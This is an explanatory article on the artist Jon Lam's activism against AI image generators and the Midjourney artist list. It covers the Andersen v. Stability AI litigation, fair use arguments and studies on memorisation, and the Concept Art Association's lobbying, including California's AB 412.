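# Jon Lam's support for lawsuits, lobbying and copyright policy on AI art

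## Jon Lam's part in the campaign and the Midjourney artist list

Jon Lam is a storyboard artist who campaigns against training AI on artists' pictures without their permission. The dispute began in 2022, when companies released image generators such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, AI models that produce pictures from written prompts, to the public. The developers had trained these models on enormous numbers of pictures from the web, mostly without asking the artists. In the United States, several artists sued the developers in January 2023, in *Andersen v. Stability AI*. The Concept Art Association, an advocacy group for artists in film, games and animation, raised money for lobbying in Washington, and artists sent comments to the US Copyright Office, which had opened an inquiry into AI. Lam supports these efforts but is not a plaintiff in the case. Much of the work attributed to the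 movement as a whole was done by others, above all the illustrator Karla Ortiz, who is a plaintiff.

Lam started in comics and character design, then moved into storyboarding, which is drawing a scene shot by shot before animation begins. He told Toon Boom in the interview *Jon Lam on Echonauts and upgrading your visual storytelling skills* that he storyboarded *Star Trek: Prodigy* and the cinematics for Blizzard's game *Overwatch 2* before becoming a senior storyboard artist at Riot Games, the company behind *League of Legends*.

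Lam founded Create Don't Scrape with his wife, Gen Lam. LightBox Expo's *Jon Lam* (2023), his speaker page for the art convention, describes Create Don't Scrape's mission as connecting artists with sympathetic computer scientists, "lawmakers, and legal parties" to inform legislation and the public. At the convention in October 2023, Lam sat on a panel with Ortiz and the computer scientist Ben Zhao. Zhao's group at the University of Chicago makes Glaze, a program that alters a picture so that AI models misread its style.

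Lam has spoken more directly about the lawsuit than about lobbying or copyright policy. His connection to the lobbying is weaker, consisting of a mission that mentions lawmakers and a link to his site on the Concept Art Association's fundraising page. Neither is a position on a particular bill or on the Copyright Office's inquiry, so the detailed demands that Ortiz and the Association made should be credited only to them.

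### How a generator learns from pictures

A developer first needs captioned images as training data. A common source was LAION-5B, a public index of 5.85 billion image links with captions, which a German nonprofit built by scraping, the automated copying of material from websites. The index holds links rather than pictures, so anyone who trains on it must first download the pictures. The artists' lawyers emphasize this step in the Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), since it involves making a full copy of each work, whatever the finished model contains.

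During training, software adds random noise to a picture, and the model estimates that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. The software measures the error and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce it. After a very large number of rounds, the model can start from pure noise and remove it step by step to produce a picture that fits a prompt.

When a word often appears in captions for a certain kind of picture, using it in a prompt makes an image generator more likely to produce that kind of picture. Artists' names work the same way. If enough captions pair "Grzegorz Rutkowski" with lavish fantasy scenes, typing the name will tend to produce such scenes. Using a generator to make pictures that resemble a particular artist's work is called style mimicry. Lam's objection to it is personal. In a video essay covered in Cartoon Brew's *Artists Share AI Experiences And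 Anxieties In New Video Essay*, he spoke of friends who had struggled for a decade or more "just to see someone else wearing their face and parading it." The plaintiff Kelly McKernan reported that the top search result for McKernan's own name was a picture someone had made with Midjourney, using that name in the prompt.

### What copyright covers

US copyright law is poorly suited to preventing style mimicry because it protects works but not styles. Anyone may paint in Rutkowski's style, but copying a particular Rutkowski painting requires permission or a legal excuse. Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard law professor who founded a group that defends fan art, made this point to Ivanova (2024) in *Andy Warhol's Factory made a fortune off other people's work*. Her example was the "Warholize" button in image-editing software, which people had not seen as a problem before generators arrived.

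An artist who wants to sue therefore has to find a copy. It may be in the output, if a generated picture closely resembles a specific work, or in the training, for which the developer downloaded whole pictures. The training claim reaches far more artists, and the main defence to it is fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying. Under section 107 of the Copyright Act, courts weigh four factors:

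1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it does something new with the work.
2. The nature of the work. Art and fiction get stronger protection than factual material.
3. How much of the work the copier took, and how important that part was. Training ordinarily takes the whole picture.
4. The effect on the market for the work, or on its value. Here the artists point to generated pictures as cheap substitutes for their own.

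No single fair use factor settles a case, but in 2023 the Supreme Court gave the artists some encouragement on the first one when it ruled for the photographer Lynn Goldsmith and against the Andy Warhol Foundation. The Foundation had licensed a Warhol print of Goldsmith's portrait of Prince to a magazine publisher and paid Goldsmith nothing. Keith Kupferschmid, head of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, took the decision to mean that AI developers would almost certainly need permission. Tushnet disagreed, because Warhol had worked from one photograph, whereas the value of a training set lies in the whole mass of pictures. That distinction is fair, but if each artist's share is tiny, artists also have a good reason to sue as a class, with a few named plaintiffs acting for a much larger group.

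The artists demand consent, credit and compensation. That phrase heads the complaint and also appeared in the description of Lam's convention panel. Copyright gives some leverage over consent and compensation, since an owner who can forbid copying can also charge for it, but it does much less for credit.

Smithsonian Magazine's *Viral Lists Reveal Artists Whose Work May Have Trained an A.I. Art* recounts a 2022 *Forbes* interview in which David Holz, Midjourney's founder and chief executive, acknowledged that the company had not asked living artists for consent. His reason was that there was no automatic way to trace a picture on the internet back to its owner.

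### The posts of 31 December 2023

Lam's best-documented intervention was a post on X on 31 December 2023. It contained screenshots from Midjourney's server on Discord, the chat platform through which customers used the generator. Commander's Herald's *Art By MTG Artists Scraped By AI, Developing Lawsuit Claims* reproduces the post in full. The post begins "Midjourney developers caught discussing laundering" and accuses them of building a database of artists, "dehumanized to styles", to train on. Lam added that the material was in evidence in the lawsuit, and told "prompt engineers", people who pride themselves on writing good prompts, that their skills were not their own. The next day, according to Ocula, he tweeted a link to a Google spreadsheet of artists' names.

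Some messages in the screenshots are much stronger evidence than others. In some, Holz says the names that users could type to get a style came from "wikipedia and magic the gathering", as ICv2 reported. (*Magic: The Gathering* is a trading card game whose cards credit their illustrators.) In another, which The Art Newspaper described only as an apparent post by Holz, he welcomes the addition of 16,000 artists. Elsewhere, a chat member sarcastically remarks that developers need only use scraped datasets and then forget what they trained on: "Boom legal problems solved forever". Four people reacted with an approving emoji. This remark is presumably what Lam meant by laundering, but a joke in a chat room is weak evidence that the company had a plan.

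Hyperallergic's *Database of Artists Used to Train AI Leaks to the Public* also mentions a message in which the software developer Brad Templeton appears to warn Holz of a possible "copyright problem" in training on real artists' work. This message may matter more than the others. If a court found infringement, the warning could bear on whether the copying was wilful, and US law allows higher damages for wilful copying.

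Holz posted the link to the list himself in February 2022 to promote the generator, although several outlets wrote of a leak and Lam's word "caught" suggests one. According to the Joseph Saveri Law Firm, Holz's comment and the list had stayed up ever since. The firm filed the names in court on 29 November 2023. Lam's posts a month later made the list widely known, and Midjourney's spreadsheet became inaccessible soon afterwards.

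Lam also tried to use the attention to build support for the case. According to Cosmic Book News' *Comic Book Artists Part Of Database Used to Train Midjourney AI*, he asked fans to alert any favourite artists they found on the list, and asked the artists to send complaints to the Saveri firm. The Art Newspaper reported that he urged the artists to join as additional plaintiffs and quoted his insistence that the lawsuit was "still alive and well". He had reason to stress this because the judge had dismissed most of the original complaint in October.

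Lam was right that the case was alive, but The Art Newspaper was wrong to report that Midjourney had already failed to get the claim against it dismissed. Judge William Orrick recalls in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2024) that the only claim to survive in October 2023 was one against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. The copyright claims against Midjourney did not survive a motion to dismiss until August 2024. The order also names the same ten plaintiffs as the complaint of November 2023, so Lam's appeal had not by then added any named plaintiffs. It may still have brought the lawyers useful examples. Listed artists could also benefit without signing up, if the judge certifies a proposed class of everyone on the list whose name users had typed into prompts.

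### Two lists, often merged

The court exhibit reproduces a tab labelled "Artists", with a little over 4,700 entries, from a Google spreadsheet titled "Midjourney Style List". The other list, a spreadsheet that circulated online under the same title, has some 16,000 names, which Smithsonian Magazine reported were "proposed additions". The two look like parts of one document, but only the shorter one is in the exhibit. It is also unclear from the word "proposed" how many of the 16,000 names Midjourney ever used. Holz apparently welcomed the additions, which suggests that the company meant to use them but does not show that it did.

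Much of the coverage did not distinguish between the two lists. ArtAsiaPacific wrote as if there were a single list, which the plaintiffs had added to their complaint. Ivanova put the number of names and styles in the plaintiffs' filing at 20,000, perhaps by adding the two lists together. The Daily Dot's *'Are you on it?'* (2024) quotes an X user who believed that Midjourney had produced the list in court and admitted to scraping everyone on it. The plaintiffs produced it, and it contains no admission about scraping.

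### What a name on the list proves

The exhibit lists the Nintendo 64, the Sega Saturn, several PlayStation models and Riot Games, Lam's employer, alongside painters and cartoonists. M. C. Escher appears twice, with different spacing, and Salvador Dalí appears both with and without the accent. One name still has a bracketed footnote number attached, as in a Wikipedia article. The list also includes *Magic* designers who occasionally drew a card, and a child who drew one at the age of six for a charity release. These entries fit Holz's own account of where the names came from. Somebody seems to have copied the names in bulk from reference pages without checking them against the pictures in the training data.

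A name's presence on the list does not show that Midjourney copied any particular work by that person. ICv2 noticed that the list omits well-known comics artists such as Dav Pilkey and Greg Capullo, but their work could easily be among billions of scraped images. Some of the listed artists' work is no longer under copyright, since Paul Cézanne died in 1906 and the calligrapher Ouyang Xun died in the seventh century.

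The list is still evidence about Midjourney's training data. Its chief executive was advertising artists' names as prompts, and a name works as a prompt only if the generator has learned to associate it with certain pictures. For a popular living illustrator, that association most likely comes from captioned copies of the illustrator's own work. But fan imitations may also be captioned with the name, and a copyright claim has to identify a specific work.

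To fill that gap, the plaintiffs searched the LAION indexes for their own names and found individual pictures there. Their lawyers then quoted a February 2022 message in which Holz said that Midjourney's data came from private partners and "some open ones like laion". This evidence is much stronger than the list that went viral. Tushnet thought the list, which the technology site *The Register* had called a smoking gun, changed little: "We always knew that Midjourney copied a bunch of stuff." For Tushnet, the question was whether the copying was fair use.

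Midjourney did not answer requests for comment from *Fortune* or Hyperallergic, but it responded in court, and Orrick summarises its arguments in his August 2024 order. The company argued that any resemblance between its output and the plaintiffs' art could equally come from works they had never registered, or from elements that copyright does not protect. It also argued that publishing the list of names does not imply that the artists endorse the product, and that the plaintiffs did not deny that the generator recognises the listed artists' work. With this last point, Midjourney comes close to conceding part of what Lam had complained of, although recognising a style is not the same as having copied a particular picture.

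Orrick let both sets of claims go forward without deciding who was right. The list was most directly relevant to the endorsement claims, which five of the listed artists had brought under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. Those claims depend on whether a reasonable customer would have thought that the artists approved of Midjourney, not on whether Midjourney copied their pictures.

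## Andersen v. Stability AI: the claims, the rulings and the schedule

The webcomic artist Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz filed the case on 13 January 2023 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt, an online gallery whose image generator, DreamUp, runs on Stable Diffusion. Knowing Machines, a research project on training data, lists claims over copyright infringement, the right of publicity, unfair competition, DeviantArt's privacy policies and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids removing copyright information such as a credit line.

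In the first complaint, the artists' lawyers called Stable Diffusion a "21st-century collage tool" that held compressed copies of its training images. They argued that every picture it produced was therefore an infringing derivative work, meaning an unauthorised adaptation. But they also conceded that an output was unlikely to match any particular training image closely, which made their argument hard to defend.

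Judge Orrick dismissed most of the complaint on 30 October 2023. McKernan and Ortiz lost their copyright claims because they had not registered their works with the Copyright Office, which US law generally requires before an owner can sue. Andersen had registered some of hers, so her claim that Stability AI had copied them for training survived. According to *Artist’s Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward*, by the law firm Fenwick, Orrick doubted that infringement in training could make every output infringing. He allowed the artists to amend their complaint and told them to explain what they meant by compressed copies and what each company had done.

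The plaintiffs filed an amended complaint in November. Seven more artists joined, including Grzegorz Rutkowski, and the plaintiffs added Runway, which had helped develop Stable Diffusion, as a defendant. Their lawyers now relied on experiments in which researchers had got image generators to reproduce training images.

### What survived in August 2024

On 12 August 2024, Orrick let the core of the new complaint go forward. He was ruling on motions to dismiss, so he had to assume the artists' factual allegations were true and decide only whether they amounted to a legal claim.

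| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Direct copyright infringement, against all four companies | Survived | The artists plausibly alleged copying, and fair use depends on evidence |
| Inducing users to infringe, against Stability AI and Runway | Survived | The alleged facts suggested a model that could reproduce works by design |
| False endorsement and trade dress, against Midjourney | Survived | What customers believed is a question of fact |
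| DMCA | Fell for good | The outputs were not identical copies with the copyright information taken out |
| Unjust enrichment | Fell, with leave to amend | Federal copyright law displaces state claims that cover the same ground |
| Breach of contract, against DeviantArt | Fell for good | The artists identified no promise in the user terms that DeviantArt had broken |

The simplest of the surviving theories concerns copying during training. Because it rests on the downloads alone, it needs the least argument about technology.

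The artists also argue that the model is itself an infringing copy. The Copyright Act defines a copy as an object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, with a machine if necessary. The artists say the numbers inside Stable Diffusion qualify because the right prompt will retrieve a picture from them. Orrick accepted that a work could be present in the model as a mathematical representation, but left open whether the evidence would show that the plaintiffs' works are.

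Under the distribution theory, if the model is a copy of the pictures, giving someone the model also gives them the pictures. The theory matters because Stability AI and Runway put the model files online for anyone to download. It could also apply to businesses that had no part in the training but pass the model on. It fails if the model contains no protected work.

In an inducement claim, the infringer is the user who generates a copy of a protected picture, and the company is liable if it distributed the tool with the aim of promoting that use. As evidence of that aim, the artists quoted Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, who had boasted that the company compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. Orrick did not think he could yet separate this theory from direct infringement. He wrote, in a passage that opens IPWatchdog's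 *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024), that the classification depends on how the model works and how people other than Stability AI use it.

The artists' Lanham Act claims are against Midjourney alone. Their false endorsement claim concerns the published list of artists' names. Their trade dress claim concerns the distinctive look by which customers recognise whose goods they are buying. The trade dress claim is the closest the case comes to the complaint about style mimicry, because the artists are in effect seeking trademark protection for style, which copyright does not protect. It will be hard to prove, because they must define a look that is consistent across many pictures and show that the public takes it as a sign of who made them.

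Ortiz called the order a huge win and looked forward to discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents. Discovery was useful to the artists because they could now ask Midjourney and Runway what they had trained on. But Orrick had heard no evidence on how the models work and had not considered the merits of fair use, so the order was not a finding that image generators infringe. Fenwick had pointed out that the 2023 ruling was not precedential, and the same is true of this one, so another judge could disagree about the same model.

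### Does the model contain the pictures?

A little arithmetic shows why the first complaint ran into trouble. An early public version of Stable Diffusion was a file of about 4 gigabytes, and its developers drew on some 2.3 billion captioned images to train it:

4,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 2,300,000,000 images ≈ 1.7 bytes per image

One byte holds roughly one letter of plain text. An uncompressed picture at the model's working size, 512 by 512 pixels with three bytes per pixel, is 786,432 bytes. Fitting every training picture into the file would mean shrinking each one by a factor of about 450,000, and no known method of compression comes near that while leaving a recognisable picture. Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made this argument in *How We Think About Copyright and AI Art* (2023), using the larger figure of five billion images, which leaves less than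 one byte for each. Mostaque's boast cannot have been literally true of all the images either.

Stable Diffusion does sometimes reproduce its training images. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2023) took the captions of the 350,000 images that occurred most often in its training data and generated 500 pictures from each. Among the 175 million results, they found near-copies of 109 training images. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Gowthami Somepalli and colleagues (2022) used a looser test that also counted copied parts of a picture, such as a background. About 1.9% of the pictures they generated strongly resembled a training image, although they checked against only 12 million training images.

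These results are consistent with the arithmetic because 1.7 bytes is an average, and training does not divide the model's capacity equally among images. The model can retain much more of a picture that appears hundreds of times in the training data than of one that appears once. Even if the model stored all 109 images as ordinary compressed files of 50,000 bytes each, they would take up about 5.5 megabytes, or 0.14% of the model's file.

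The companies emphasise how rare the near-copies are. Carlini and colleagues recovered about three in every 10,000 of the images they tried, having picked those most likely to be recoverable. On this view, memorisation is a fault that developers can reduce by deleting duplicate training images, and the rest of the model consists of general knowledge about pictures. The artists reply that a copy of one protected work is still a copy, regardless of whether the model memorised the other two billion images. They can add that the researchers' total is a minimum, since different prompts or a longer search might recover more.

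Both arguments seem right but limited, and together they suggest the artists should not rest their whole case on the claim that the model stores their works. The extraction studies make it plausible that a model contains some works, but they do not show that it contains Andersen's, and they give little support to a claim on behalf of every artist in the training data. A court might have to test the model picture by picture, which is awkward for a class action, whereas a claim about copying during training avoids that difficulty.

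European judges have split on whether an AI model contains copies of the works it was trained on. During the London trial of *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the photo agency dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. It still argued that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this in November 2025. She held that an infringing copy could be intangible, such as software, but that Stable Diffusion was not one because it had never stored or reproduced the photographs. Getty won only a narrow trade mark point, over generated pictures that included its watermark. A week later, a regional court in Munich held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics that they had memorised and could reproduce.

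Getty took its defeat to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The London judgment is unfavourable to the artists' theories about the model and its distribution, because it concerned the same product. But it rests on a British statute and the evidence in that trial, and Orrick is free to ignore it. It also did not decide whether the training itself was legal. Getty is pursuing that claim in the United States, in the same district as *Andersen*, where Judge Trina Thompson refused in April 2026 to dismiss most of its suit over more than 12 million photographs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026).

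### The companies' case for fair use

The defence starts from the fact that copyright does not protect the way light falls on water, the anatomy of a horse or the conventions of fantasy painting. A model learns such regularities by comparing enormous numbers of pictures, which someone must first copy. American courts have excused this kind of copying before. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose decisions bind Orrick, ruled for Accolade, which had copied whole game programs to find out how to make its own games run on Sega's console. Although Accolade then competed with Sega, the court found the copying fair because Accolade wanted the unprotected workings of the programs and its own games were new.

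For image generators, the argument is that the copies made for training stay out of public view and nearly all the outputs are new pictures. On this view, if illustrators lose work to those pictures, the competition is lawful, just as it would be from a talented newcomer. If a generator produces a near-copy, the copyright owner can sue over that picture.

Two of the defendants, Midjourney and Runway, have recently made public benefit central to their case. In October they offered a 35-page brief in support of OpenAI and Microsoft, arguing that generative AI drives human creativity and that its benefits to the public weigh strongly towards fair use. *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026), published by PayAuthors, a site that tracks AI copyright litigation, summarises the brief. Neither company was a party to the OpenAI litigation, so the brief suggests that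 they expect to depend heavily on its outcome.

Stability AI has gone further in a parallel suit by EVOX Productions, which says that its car photographs were in the LAION datasets. According to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026), Stability AI argues that training a general-purpose image model on the photographs was fair use as a matter of law. It also argues that EVOX is trying to own a photographic "look", that users rather than the company generate the outputs, and that EVOX sued more than three years after the model and datasets became public. The argument about delay doesn't threaten Andersen's case, because she sued within months of Stable Diffusion's release. The other arguments would apply almost unchanged to the artists' case. DeviantArt separately argues that it merely ran a model that others had trained. The EVOX court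 has scheduled a hearing for 11 January 2027, so it could rule on Stable Diffusion and fair use well before Orrick reaches the question.

The fair use case is weakest on market harm. Accolade studied Sega's programs to make its own games compatible with Sega's console. A developer who trains on an illustrator's portfolio gets a product that can supply what the illustrator sells, at almost no cost and in unlimited amounts. At that scale, the comparison with a talented newcomer is less convincing. The companies' best response is that the scale comes from the technology, not from copying any one portfolio.

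### What other American rulings imply

As of 5 November 2026, American courts had not settled whether AI developers may train on copyrighted work (Williams, 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*). Most of the rulings by then concerned text, and they were inconsistent.

Two decisions of June 2025, both from Orrick's district, favoured developers. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training language models on copyrighted books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not, according to the law firm BakerHostetler. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. The settlement is less encouraging for artists than its size suggests, because the authors' leverage came from piracy, while LAION's links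 led mostly to pictures on ordinary public websites. Alsup's decision to assess the library separately from the training may help the artists, because a developer that downloaded pictures and kept them for other purposes might have to justify that too.

*Kadrey v. Meta*, decided two days later, is more useful to the artists even though the authors lost. Judge Vince Chhabria found Meta's use highly transformative, meaning it served a very different purpose from the books. The authors therefore had to win decisively on market harm, but they had presented no evidence of it, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026). Chhabria also described how a better-prepared case might succeed. He reasoned that a model flooding the market with competing works could count as harm even when no output copies a particular book, a view the US Copyright Office had also taken. Alsup had rejected this market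 dilution theory, likening it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. The disagreement is probably the most important one for the artists, who would find it easier than most novelists to show that buyers accept generated work as a substitute. They will still need figures on lost commissions or falling fees, because anecdotes are unlikely to be enough.

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, an appeals court in Philadelphia, gave copyright owners a clearer win. Ross Intelligence had used thousands of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database, to train a search engine for lawyers. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held that this was not fair use because Ross wanted to compete directly and used the material for a highly similar purpose. The search engine returned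 only passages from judges' opinions, so its users never saw the headnotes. The artists can cite the case to show that keeping copied material out of the outputs does not automatically excuse copying it for training.

How far the reasoning extends is disputed. The judge stressed that Ross's product "was not a generative AI", and Third Circuit decisions do not bind courts in California. Madigan's Copyright Alliance post, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), argues that the analysis should concern companies sued over generative AI. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use. Orrick could reasonably distinguish the case because Ross built a rival research service out of an existing one, whereas an image generator has many uses that do not affect an illustrator's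 market.

Two other appellate rulings have narrowed the artists' options. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Cox v. Sony* to limit internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement, making it depend on the provider's intent. Midjourney has cited the ruling in seeking to narrow a suit by Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal. The studios reply that it does not protect companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The artists' theory fits the studios' reading because they pleaded inducement, but they will have to rely more on Mostaque's boast to prove what Stability AI intended. In September the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of DMCA claims over an AI coding tool in *Doe v. GitHub*, as PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026)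 reports. That leaves the artists little prospect of reviving their own DMCA claims on appeal.

The next fair use ruling from Orrick's district may come in a dispute between music publishers and Anthropic over song lyrics. Judge Eumi Lee appeared open to fair use on 21 October, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later she called the company's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the outputs at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Her remarks are a poor guide to how she will rule.

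### The schedule

*Andersen* was the first copyright suit against generative AI companies, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows these cases, and it has moved more slowly than many that came after it. At the start of 2026, the summary judgment hearing was set for 4 November that year. In February, Orrick moved it to 17 February 2027, largely granting a request from the artists. On 28 September, again at their request and over Stability AI's opposition, he postponed it to 29 September 2027.

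PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) sets out the steps in between:

- **8 December 2026:** opening expert reports
- **25 January 2027:** responses to those reports
- **11 March 2027:** replies
- **12 April 2027:** end of expert discovery
- **17 June 2027:** motions for class certification and summary judgment
- **29 July and 3 September 2027:** oppositions, then replies
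- **29 September 2027:** hearing on both sets of motions

Orrick has set no trial date. He told the parties that they could not change the dates for the opening reports, the final replies or the hearing by agreement, and wrote, "I do not expect to grant any further continuances." On 6 October, in the latest order on record, he refused a joint request for more time on contention interrogatories, the written questions that require each side to explain the basis of its claims.

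The copyright claims against all four companies are still pending, as are the Lanham Act claims against Midjourney. The delay puts the artists at a disadvantage because other judges will probably rule on fair use first, on evidence the artists did not choose. But it also gives their experts time to study those rulings and build the evidence of market harm that the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lacked. At the hearing, Orrick will consider whether ten artists can represent a much larger class and whether either side should win any claim without a trial. If he refuses to certify a class, the ten can continue on their own behalf, but other artists would have to bring their own suits.

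## The Concept Art Association's fundraising and lobbying

The Concept Art Association's *Protecting Artists from AI Technologies*, an appeal on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe, opened in December 2022, a month before the artists sued. The first-year budget came to $270,000:

- $187,500 for a full-time lobbyist in Washington
- $40,000 for an employee to coordinate policy and publicity, plus $10,700 in payroll taxes
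- $17,500 for meetings and an educational event for legislators
- $6,000 for Copyright Alliance membership, half of it to help other artists' groups join
- $8,300 for GoFundMe's fees and software

The fundraising page shows $285,560 from about 5,200 donors, or roughly $55 each. For the second year, the Concept Art Association budgeted $283,460. It kept the lobbyist at the same pay, added labour to the lobbyist's work on intellectual property, and dropped the coordinator. It carried over about $12,000 and asked for the rest on a separate page, which shows only $41,930 from 490 donations. That amount would pay the lobbyist for less than three months. The association may have had other income, and it was still backing legislation in 2026.

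Lam does not appear in either budget or in the association's list of meetings.

### The demands

The association wanted to change how developers train image generators and what they must do about past training. One of its demands was algorithmic disgorgement, an order requiring a company to delete data it wrongly obtained or a model trained on that data.

| Demand | Would it need a new law? |
|---|---|
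| Train only on public-domain material or legally purchased stock photographs | Yes, if courts decide that training is fair use. If they don't, owners can already insist on a licence |
| Make opt-in the standard, with upfront payments and royalties | The same, although a rule covering every artist would need Congress |
| Remove artists' work from datasets and models by algorithmic disgorgement | Not necessarily. Courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, and a federal agency has already made companies delete models |
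| Pay every affected artist a sum for each generated picture, including back pay | Almost certainly, unless companies agreed to it in a contract or settlement |

The first two demands therefore depend heavily on the rulings that the *Andersen* plaintiffs are waiting for.

Disgorgement has a precedent, but not in copyright. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition models because the company had misled its users. The remedy would be drastic for image generators. Developers have no reliable way to remove the influence of particular pictures from a large model, so they would have to destroy the whole model and train another. Even then, a court could not easily recall the copies of Stable Diffusion that people have already downloaded.

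### From donations to meetings

The association hired the lobbyist Cindi Merifield and joined several coalitions, including the Copyright Alliance and the Human Artistry Campaign, a group of more than 140 organisations. Merifield and other creators' groups then met with congressional offices from both parties. In May 2023 the association brought artists to Washington for two days, where they met legislators' staff and attended a House hearing on AI and copyright. On the last evening, Ortiz and two other concept artists, Steven Zapata and Matthew Cunningham, showed their work to about 80 legislators, staff and lobbyists. The association also arranged a meeting with the head of the Copyright Office.

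The association claims to have influenced two proposals. In June 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, published a framework for AI legislation that included a promise to "support our creators by addressing copyright concerns". The association says that Schumer's staff had met its team beforehand, and that he had listened to its pleas and those of other creators. It also says that Representative Ted Lieu's office took up its suggestions for a bill to set up an AI commission. The association had suggested limiting the seats any one industry could hold and guaranteeing a place for the creative community.

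Both claims are the association's own account. Official documents confirm that Ortiz testified to the Senate and that she and Zapata spoke to the FTC, but it is much harder to show that a meeting changed a text. The association says several groups were pressing Schumer on the same point. Federal lobbying disclosures could not settle the question, because they list the issues a lobbyist raised and the chambers or agencies contacted, not why a legislator chose certain words. Neither text became law, because Schumer's framework was not a bill and Lieu's bill did not pass.

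The association credits its meetings with Senator Chris Coons, who chaired the subcommittee on intellectual property, for Ortiz's invitation to testify on 12 July 2023. Ortiz (2023), in *AI and Copyright*, her written testimony, said she was not opposed to AI and asked Congress for three things:

1. Confirm in the Copyright Act that only human authors can hold copyright.
2. Empower existing agencies to regulate training data. They could require disclosure, for example, or stop companies from using data gathered for research in commercial products.
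3. Let people sue in federal court, with statutory damages, if a company trained on their data without consent. Statutory damages are sums set by law, which a plaintiff can claim without proving a financial loss.

Ortiz's own copyright claims failed that October because she had not registered her work. The third might have helped her with those claims if Congress had not required registration here too.

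Her argument for opt-in was the strongest part of the testimony. Some companies had begun offering an opt-out, but an artist would have to find every model, follow every update and list the works involved while the training data remained secret. Other people might also repost the pictures, and opting out after a model has been trained is too late.

Some of her evidence was weaker. She quoted an estimate that Lensa, a portrait app running on Stable Diffusion, could have produced 23.5 million pictures very similar to training images. The calculation multiplied 25 million downloads by 50 pictures each and by 1.88%, the rate of such close matches in Somepalli and colleagues' experiment. But the experiment used captions from the training data as prompts, whereas Lensa's customers uploaded photographs of themselves. The estimate's author conceded that this difference might skew the result.

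The testimony was more moderate than the fundraising appeal. Ortiz did not ask for a payment on every generated picture, and mentioned disgorgement only in a footnote.

At Ortiz's request, Merifield also arranged a meeting with the FTC. The agency held an online roundtable on 4 October 2023 with twelve speakers from the creative professions. Ortiz spoke for herself and Zapata for the association. Zapata pointed out that a studio usually owns what its artists draw for it, so it could train a model on decades of someone's work and keep "a free and tireless replica of you". The FTC's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Creative Economy Staff Report* (2023) includes the speakers' accounts. In it, the agency's staff added that training on artists' work without consent, or selling output that mimics their style, might be unfair competition even where other laws allow it. This was promising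 for the artists because such a claim would not require them to own a copyright. But the staff warned that many of the speakers' concerns lay outside the FTC's jurisdiction, and they announced no case against an image generator company.

### California's AB 412

The association's most concrete proposal was a California bill, AB 412, which Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in February 2025. The association co-sponsored it with the National Association of Voice Actors and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. (In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that promote it and often help to write it.)

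The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 412* (2026), would have let a copyright owner who supplied proof of identity and the works' registration numbers ask a developer whether it had trained on particular works. The developer would have 30 days to search its records, using methods that could recognise a cropped or resized copy, and send the owner a list of matches. If it failed to reply, the owner could give 30 days' notice and then sue for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever was greater. Each day of delay would count as a separate violation.

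This is much less than the association had wanted in 2022. AB 412 would not have required consent, payment or deletion, largely because only Congress can change copyright law. Bauer-Kahan acknowledged that limit at a hearing, according to CalMatters. Even a disclosure rule might have conflicted with federal law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) concluded that the bill probably did not create a state version of copyright, but the committee's staff could not predict whether a court would find that the bill obstructed the federal Copyright Act, which already gives owners a way to demand some information before suing.

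Supporters of the bill argued that an artist who suspects copying can often find out only by filing an expensive lawsuit. The association argued that developers would benefit too, because they could reassure artists whose work they had not used and negotiate with the others. But the bill covered only registered work, and many illustrators do not register theirs. It also exempted models trained entirely on free public datasets, which might have excluded a generator trained only on LAION-5B, although artists could search that index themselves. The bill would have been more useful against companies that keep their training data secret.

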